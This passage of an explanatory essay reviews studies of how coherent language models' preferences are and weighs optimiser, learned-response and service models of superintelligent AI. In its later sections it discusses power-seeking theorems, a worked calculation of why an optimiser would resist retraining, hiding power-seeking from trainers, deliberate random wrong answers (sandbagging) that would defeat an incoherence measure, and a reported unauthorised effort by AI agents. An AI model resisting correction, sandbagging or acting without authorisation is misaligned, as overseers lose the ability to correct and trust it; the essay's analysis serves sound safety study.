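| Continuity | change its preference smoothly as an investment changes | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | avoid cycles among three investments | 0.86 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | treat two identical investments alike | 0 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | keep the same odds between two investments when a clearly worse third appears | 0.12 to 0.92 |

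The models ranked investments almost as consistently as an ideal agent would, but irrelevant details, such as an option they weren't going to choose, affected how strongly they favoured one investment over another. Most of the models with public weights also favoured whichever option came first. Buchanan and Foster averaged out this bias by asking questions in both orders before scoring transitivity, so someone who asks each question only once may get less consistent answers. They found that the instability appears only when the options are close in value.

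All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster estimate that Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) would choose a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35% over an 8% return with a standard deviation of 20%, while Mistral's Ministral 3 would choose the safer investment. Both models scored above 0.95 for transitivity, so models that are about equally consistent can still have different preferences.

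### When the options vary

Utilities that fit one list of outcomes may not extend to slightly different outcomes. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made each into a ladder of weaker and stronger versions. A ladder might run in seven steps from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They had models choose between every step of 100 ladders and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes if, against the same statement, it chooses each step at least as often as the steps below it. For example, if it sometimes chooses a decent generator over a free holiday, it should choose an excellent generator over the holiday at least as often.

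The average pass rate across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting was 59.5%. The table shows the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (writing out a chain of thought before answering).

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
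| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. But reasoning made GLM-4.5 less consistent, and GPT-5.4 is the only family here with more than one size.

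Models fail even though they can tell the steps apart. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. But one reversal anywhere on a ladder is enough to fail. If each of the six moves up the ladder had an independent 8% chance of a reversal, a model would pass only about 61% of the time. A model could therefore get the average score while respecting the order at more than nine moves in ten.

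The test is also lenient, because a model that ignores the steps will pass. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its choices showed a detectable trend along the ladder in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration. This need not be a fault, since a model may reasonably prefer a cure for cancer to any generator. But reasoning also reduced the share of detectable trends in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its apparent benefit may come from making choices less sensitive to the steps.

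A reversal doesn't have to mean that a model's preferences conflict, either. Someone with a preferential gap might pick the egg over the album, and the album over the egg plus a dollar, without having a preference in either case. A forced choice can't distinguish her from someone whose preferences are circular.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that several families of models complied more with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms when they reasoned first. Reasoning models also tended to maximise expected winnings when they were given no goal. But this consistency was fragile, since a prompt that told models to feel mild fear made them refuse every gamble.

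Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's values fit a fixed list of outcomes, while Ajayi and colleagues ran the harder test of whether the same values extend to new outcomes. Although these questions partly differ, the two papers' claims about model size conflict. Ajayi and colleagues have narrower evidence. They also point out that companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

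Inconsistencies are easier to find when a model has to give amounts of money. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $320 for a direct flight and $250 for one with a stop. It should then also say that the traveller would pay up to $70 more for the direct flight. If it says $40, no single utility function in dollars fits its answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models questions like these about flights, apartments and hotels. They found large discrepancies that averaging over repeated answers would not remove. The models were judging what somebody else would pay, so the results don't show that the models' own preferences conflict. But they are a good reason not to let a model shop for someone based on only one kind of question.

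### Choices and conduct

An ideal agent uses the same utilities when it answers a question and when it works for a prize. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do this. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, which included political policies and lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

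They then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. For each comparison, the model wrote one version for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman used the same judging procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

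| Version expected to be better | Compared with | How often it won | Clear effect, out of 28 pairings of model and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| preferred outcome | dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| strong appeal to make an effort | no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "world-class" writer or translator | "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 10 |

The result in the first row, based on 8,400 comparisons, is indistinguishable from chance. Offering a preferred outcome also worked no better than offering nothing. The second row shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell, so the lack of improvement can't be explained by the models already doing their best.

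The models didn't simply ignore the sponsor's promise. When the promise was to fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt promised nothing. This is limited evidence that they took the promise seriously, because training may have taught them to react badly to any mention of harm, whether or not they expected the sponsor to pay.

The experiment shows that a utility function can predict a model's answers very accurately without being something the model works towards. Stated preferences may still affect some conduct. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks.

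*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tied models' choices more closely to their behavior by having 20 models from 10 providers do whatever they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then carried out the one they chose. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two professional tasks to start.

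Some of these preferences carried over from one setting to another. Wang and colleagues let models write freely, then devised questions that called for similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to real ones from the website Quora, often by a wide margin.

Researchers measured coherence by estimating how often a model's pairwise choices among three options formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would do this a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles on the Quora questions.

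Part of this trend reflects weaker models' habit of picking whichever option was in a certain position. Because the researchers shuffled the options, this habit produces cycles among the tasks. Excluding the models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60 on the Quora questions and to −0.25 on the professional tasks, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance with the 13 remaining models. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is right for judging whether someone could exploit a model, but the weaker correlations are more informative about whether more capable models have more settled values.

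These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because Wang and colleagues studied which tasks models choose and did not test whether they work harder on the ones they prefer. A person may choose gardening over accounting every time and still garden no better when a sponsor promises to fund her favourite charity.

In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the small Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This result is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' findings, because the two models are at opposite ends of their capability range. Reasoning may explain some of the difference. The six most capable models in Wang and colleagues' experiments could all reason before answering, and the six least capable did not, so reasoning may contribute as much to their trend as capability does.

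### Repeated attempts at the same task

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, which he called the hot mess theory. He was questioning an assumption behind many fears about superintelligent AI, that it would be "supercoherent" and pursue a single goal in everything it did. He based the theory partly on a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the second.

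This evidence is weak. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the respondents were his friends. They may also have had a different kind of coherence in mind. One LessWrong commenter agrees that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, in the sense that its parts work together less efficiently. But a large, badly coordinated company can still pursue profit more effectively than a small, well-coordinated one.

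Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They divide a model's error into bias and variance, as in the restaurant example, except that the variance comes from repeated attempts by one trained model. They then define

error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

with both totals taken over all the questions in a set. The table applies this to a single question whose right answer is 10.

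| Answers on repeated attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 and 14 equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 12 and 16 equally often | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10 and 12 equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last two rows show that a system can become much more accurate and more error-incoherent at the same time.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. For multiple-choice questions, they adapted the decomposition to the probabilities that a model gives each option. For programming problems, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

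In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each science question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much less consistent, though about as accurate on average.

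This seems to contradict the evidence that reasoning makes stated choices more consistent, but the studies compare different things. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off. When Hägele and colleagues similarly raised the amount of reasoning they allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model's reasoning has gone wrong than the cause of its inconsistency.

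Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones because bias fell faster than variance, although this trend was noisy. The trend was clearer when Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, their average result approached the right minimum faster than their results became consistent.

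Ensembling, or combining several attempts, reduces variance. If a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, its error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 1 and error-incoherence to 0.5, and averaging sixteen cuts error-incoherence to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, using ensembles of up to 32 attempts. The method works for exam questions but is often impractical for actions, since an agent can't undo an action such as sending an email and replace it with an average of several attempts.

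### Variance and goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The main objection is that variance in a system's errors doesn't show that it lacks a goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night varies his method and usually fails, but his goal stays the same. Error-incoherence measures how a system misses a target that the researchers set, which may differ from the system's own goal.

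*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related problem about proportions. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely error-incoherent, but it makes hardly any errors. A rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that we would be in a much better position if a model's errors were that small. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. His reply is fair about the errors the paper measures, but a low error on exam questions doesn't show what a system would do if its own aims and its instructions diverged.

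The same post objects that the paper assumes systems are not deceptive. A system could hide its ability by deliberately giving wrong answers at random, which would raise its error-incoherence even though it was following a plan. Nothing suggests that the models in these experiments did this, but the measure could not detect it if they had.

Hägele and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where training rewards the right thing. If it rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, since a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more reliably. They also argue that few of the ways a complex system can behave amount to optimising a fixed goal, so nobody should expect AI systems to do so without considerable effort. But AI companies are making that effort, and another commenter on the LessWrong post points out that the industry explicitly wants systems that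 stay coherent over long periods.

Hägele and colleagues' research also dates from the summer of 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that a large group of AI agents had sustained a shared effort that nobody had authorised. Error-incoherence compares separate attempts at a task with a known answer, so it would not detect an effort like this.

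## What limits imply for models of superintelligent AI

Current AI systems are inconsistent in several ways, but the best-known arguments about dangerous AI concern superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. These arguments usually model it as an optimiser, which does whatever best serves its objective. No real system can be an ideal agent, so the arguments depend on how well this model fits a system with limits.

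### The optimiser model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed an influential version of the model in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system might care about nothing that people care about. He also argued for what is known as instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate aims, such as survival and gathering resources, would help an agent achieve most final goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's summary of this claim, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

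Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, without assuming that designers will give an AI system a simple goal. They argue that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks will make it behave as though it wants things, since success takes persistence. They expect these wants to be complicated and different from what the designers intended.

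The model combines several claims, which require different things of the system.

| Claim | What the system must be like |
|---|---|
| It can outmanoeuvre people | better than people |
| One objective accounts for all its choices | ideally coherent |
| Its objective conflicts with what people want | no particular level of rationality |
| Power would help it achieve its objective | no particular level of rationality |
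| It will seek power whatever the cost to people | able to see the benefit, and not deterred by the cost |

Only the claim that the system has a single objective requires ideal rationality. The argument still works with the weaker claim that the system reliably steers events towards some outcomes and away from others. For example, humans took over much of the land that other great apes lived on, even though human preferences have never been fully coherent.

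Even an ideal agent may not seek power that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He therefore distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

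Suppose a system values what its factories produce, and taking control of the world would raise their output from 100 units to 1,000. It will leave people in charge if it counts the harm to them as equal to losing 2,000 units, but it will take control if it counts the harm as equal to losing 500. It maximises expected utility in both cases, so the danger depends on what it values as well as on how well it reasons.

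### Having no flaw that people can find

Yudkowsky answers the objection that no system can be ideal by arguing that a system need only be efficient relative to us. An agent is efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong, or find a better way for it to reach its goals. For example, a company's shares may turn out to have been overpriced, but most investors couldn't have known this in advance. A chess program may make mistakes that a stronger program could exploit, but a grandmaster who thinks she has found a better move than the program's is almost certainly wrong.

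If a system is efficient relative to us, we can predict its results without predicting its actions. Suppose we know its goal and can think of a plan with a 70% chance of achieving it. We should then expect the system to have at least a 70% chance of success, though we may have no idea what it will do. To us, it would look much like an optimiser, even if it were far from ideal.

But a system can be much better than people without being efficient relative to them. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally plays far better than any human professional. Researchers had trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned its strategy and used it without a computer's help. KataGo's developers trained later versions against the strategy, but researchers found new ways to beat them. So even a system that performs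 far better than people on average may have flaws they can find and exploit. A superintelligence might look for its own flaws, but it couldn't quickly check every situation in which one might appear.

A system can also be efficient relative to us and still not know a great deal. Dominitz and Manski describe how, in surveys, more data of the same kind can't make up for missing answers. Medical records have the same problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have done on another. A randomised trial could help, but trials take time and patients drop out. A superintelligence might therefore have to wait for evidence, as people do.

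### What finite computing power does to search

A chess program that searches has to examine more positions the further ahead it looks. If a system has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, there are bᵈ sequences to examine. Multiplying its computing power by k therefore lets it look further ahead by

log k / log b steps.

| Choices per step | Extra steps from 1,000 times the computing power | Extra steps from 1,000,000 times |
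|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a thousandfold increase in computing power lets a system that searches every move look only about 2 steps further ahead. If the system has learned to recognise the 2 moves worth considering at each step, the same increase lets it look about 10 steps further.

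Learned judgement makes an even greater difference to how far ahead the system can look in total. A system that can examine a billion sequences sees about 6 steps ahead with 30 choices per step, and about 30 steps ahead if learned judgement narrows the choices to 2. To look 30 steps ahead with all 30 choices, it would have to examine about 2 × 10⁴⁴ sequences.

The judgement can also be wrong. If it keeps the best choice 99% of the time at each step, and its mistakes are independent, it will keep the whole of the best 30-step sequence only about 74% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to about 21%. The system may therefore miss a plan that it had enough computing power to evaluate.

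Some problems don't grow this quickly. A route planner doesn't need to examine every path, because many paths pass through the same junction and only the shortest route to it matters. Chess programs can skip lines of play that can't affect their choice, which at best doubles how far ahead they can search. But few real decisions come with a map or a complete list of moves. A superintelligence would therefore rely heavily on learned skill, as AlphaGo Zero did, and would probably use much of any extra computing power to improve that skill through training.

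### Learned responses and long tasks

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks it matters for safety whether a system searches afresh for the best action or relies on learned responses, which is called amortised optimisation. With enough computing power, a system that searches can find plans unlike anything it has done before, while one that relies on learned responses tends to stay close to the behaviour it learned from.

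Suppose a company wants to pay less tax. A system that searches for the lowest bill may come up with a fraud that nobody has tried. A system trained to imitate careful accountants is much less likely to do this, and more training should make it imitate them better. The main risk is that it will respond badly to situations its training didn't cover. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine both methods but to rely mostly on learned responses, as people do.

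His argument is most convincing for systems trained only to imitate. AI companies also use reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever succeeds, including behaviour that nobody demonstrated. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that this training may reward power-seeking, because power often leads to useful results. Punishing power-seeking when people notice it might just teach a system to hide it. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models trained to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions.

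Learned responses can amount to pursuing a goal. A system that works on a task for days will run into unexpected obstacles, such as a broken tool or a missing file. Training for such tasks favours systems that notice when they are off course and try something else. A system can learn to do this without having a utility function or comparing every possible plan.

Developers can also add search that runs when the system acts. Sunehag describes running a language model inside a controller, a program that prompts the model for candidate answers, tests them and determines whether to try again. Even if the model only produces learned responses, the model and controller together search for an answer that passes the tests. So whether we call the system an optimiser may depend on whether we count the controller as part of it.

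Evidence on task length supports these replies to Millidge. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR put GPT-5's horizon at about three and a half hours, though a later correction to its method lowered estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so we don't know how much longer the model's horizon might be.

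A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails at half of tasks that long. If it were equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work, it would complete about 80% of 5-hour tasks and only about 1% of 100-hour tasks. METR's tasks also come with clear goals, so they test how well a model can pursue a goal it is given, not whether it has lasting goals of its own. In August 2026, METR reported an unauthorised effort by a group of AI agents, which is better evidence that systems can pursue something nobody asked for.

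### Superintelligence as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities need not belong to a single agent. Companies could provide them through many separate services, each doing a limited task and then stopping. For example, one service could design a vaccine and another could check the design for dangers, with people deciding whether to make it. Neither service would need a goal beyond its own task. Drexler thought that services like these could even develop better AI.

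His proposal shows that people could have very capable AI without building a unified optimiser, but they might still prefer to build one. If a project requires services to hand over work 200 times, and a person takes an hour to check each handover, the project will spend 200 hours waiting for people. A company that let one system run the whole project would avoid this delay and might beat a more cautious competitor.

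A group of services might also develop goals that none of them has alone. Sunehag argues that AI agents that work together have to put effort into organising themselves, and that this can lead to shared goals beyond the tasks their users assigned, such as, perhaps, keeping the group going. He thinks developers should train agents to leave authority over how the group is organised with their users. He also notes that one agent directing several workers can avoid some of the effort that independent agents spend on coordination, which gives developers another reason to prefer a more centralised system.

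### Power-seeking without maximising

A limited system may not be less likely to seek power just because it doesn't maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) support this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with a theorem about retargetable ways of making decisions. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if we can change which outcome an agent brings about by changing a setting such as its utility function.

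The theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B, across all the rearrangements of one setting, such as all the ways of assigning the same utilities to different outcomes. If every setting that makes the agent favour A can be matched with n rearrangements that make it favour B, and no rearrangement is used twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can either let a ghost kill him, or escape and then eat a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple, and death has the highest utility in two of them. In both cases, swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit makes him prefer to survive, so n is 2.

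| How Pac-Man chooses an outcome | Settings where survival is more likely | Settings where both are equally likely | Settings where death is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| at random among those with a utility of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| always death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The third row describes a satisficer. If death has a utility of 0, Pac-Man always survives. Otherwise death is one of two satisfactory outcomes, so he dies half the time. No setting makes death more likely than survival. The theorem covers every method in the table except the last, which isn't retargetable because no setting makes Pac-Man choose a fruit.

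More generally, the theorem covers any method that selects outcomes using only their expected utilities, provided B contains n copies of A. If survival led to 99 possible outcomes and death to one, at least 99 times as many settings would favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli call this power-seeking because Pac-Man keeps more options open by staying alive.

However, the agent must be able to reach the outcomes. Choosing an outcome at random is different from moving at random. A driver who picks a random destination must still steer toward it, and a Pac-Man that moved at random would soon die.

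Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example from Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards couldn't send it elsewhere. A method that explores well enough to find a sword in another room can learn to fetch it once the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. They therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable. If they are right, some systems may seem safe today only because they can't yet reach the outcomes that require power.

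A system that only imitates may not meet the theorem's condition, since changing the value of an outcome need not change what it does. This supports Millidge's view that imitation is safer than search. But if developers then reward the system for results, they may make it retargetable.

### Objections to the counting argument

Counting settings doesn't tell us how likely each one is. Thorstad makes this objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, which covered only optimal agents, but it applies here too. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder with even lower values, three-quarters of the ways of rearranging the four values would give a crime the highest value. But adding these crimes doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing, not from random rearrangement.

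Training doesn't select an AI system's values at random. Suppose 99 of every 100 possible sets of values would make a system resist being shut down, but training produces the remaining one nine times in ten. Most trained systems will then accept being shut down.

A defender of the argument could reply that developers can't control training this well. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that this agent was very simple, whereas language models understand what people want. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about how it would act. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the preferences models stated between outcomes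 had no detectable effect on how well the models worked for those outcomes.

The count also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose we treat death by each of three ghosts as a separate outcome, so that there are three ways to die and two ways to survive. If all five outcomes have different utilities, one of the deaths ranks highest in 72 of the 120 possible orderings.

Thorstad makes a similar point with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that a system could move between but never leave. If Dreamland contained enough states, the earlier theorem would imply that most reward functions favour entering it. One objection is that a sensible system wouldn't care which of these states it was in, just as Pac-Man might not care which ghost killed him. This seems right, but it assumes something about what the system values, and the counting argument was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

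Power in these theorems also differs from power over people. An agent that wants to protect whales becomes more powerful in the theorems' sense when it learns to sail, since it can then reach more outcomes. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

These objections don't refute the theorem, which still shows that a system isn't safe just because it satisfices or makes mistakes. Turner has since written that common worries about utility maximisation are subtly misguided, but he still thinks the theorem is informative about agents that choose based on outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also defends the claim that power would be useful for many goals, but not the whole argument that AI will be catastrophic.

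How often real systems will seek power is an empirical question. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case relatively strong but found no convincing examples of real systems seeking power. The agents that METR described in 2026 are closer to an example, although a group can make an unauthorised effort without seeking power.

### Failures, corrections and new options

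The optimiser model, Millidge's account of learned responses and Drexler's services lead to different predictions about how a superintelligent system would behave.

| | Optimiser | Learned responses | Separate services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | pursues the wrong objective effectively | responds badly to unfamiliar situations | passes a mistake from one service to the next |
| Reaction to correction | resists if the change would hinder its objective | changes with retraining, perhaps only in similar situations | lets people change or replace one service at a time |
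| Reaction to a new option | takes it if it serves the objective better | overlooks it unless it resembles something in training | uses it only within the service's own task |

If a system is an optimiser with the wrong objective, greater capability will make its failures worse, and it will fail in the same direction each time. If it relies on learned responses, its failures should become rarer as its training covers more situations. Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more on longer attempts, which fits the second prediction better, but they studied tasks set by people, not a system's own objective.

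An optimiser has a reason to resist correction. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its objective if nobody changes it and 20 if people retrain it. Resisting would use up 5 units and work half the time. Resisting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 55 units, more than the 20 it expects if it accepts retraining, so it will resist. A system of learned responses doesn't make this calculation, but it may have learned to avoid interruptions because it was rewarded for finishing tasks. Retraining it in one situation may not remove the habit in others. Grietzer hopes to avoid both problems by designing systems that treat openness to correction as part of acting well.

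New options are harder to plan for, because developers can't test a system's response to an option that nobody has thought of. Suppose a system that runs a warehouse accidentally gains access to the company's payroll. An ideal optimiser would immediately work out whether changing people's pay would speed up deliveries. A system of learned responses would probably ignore the payroll unless its training had included something similar.

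A system that combines search with learned judgement could do either. It can't choose to change anyone's pay until the idea comes up, but it may make many decisions. If the idea has a 1% chance of coming up in each decision, there is about a 60% chance that it won't come up in a test of 50 decisions. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day will almost certainly consider it on the first day.
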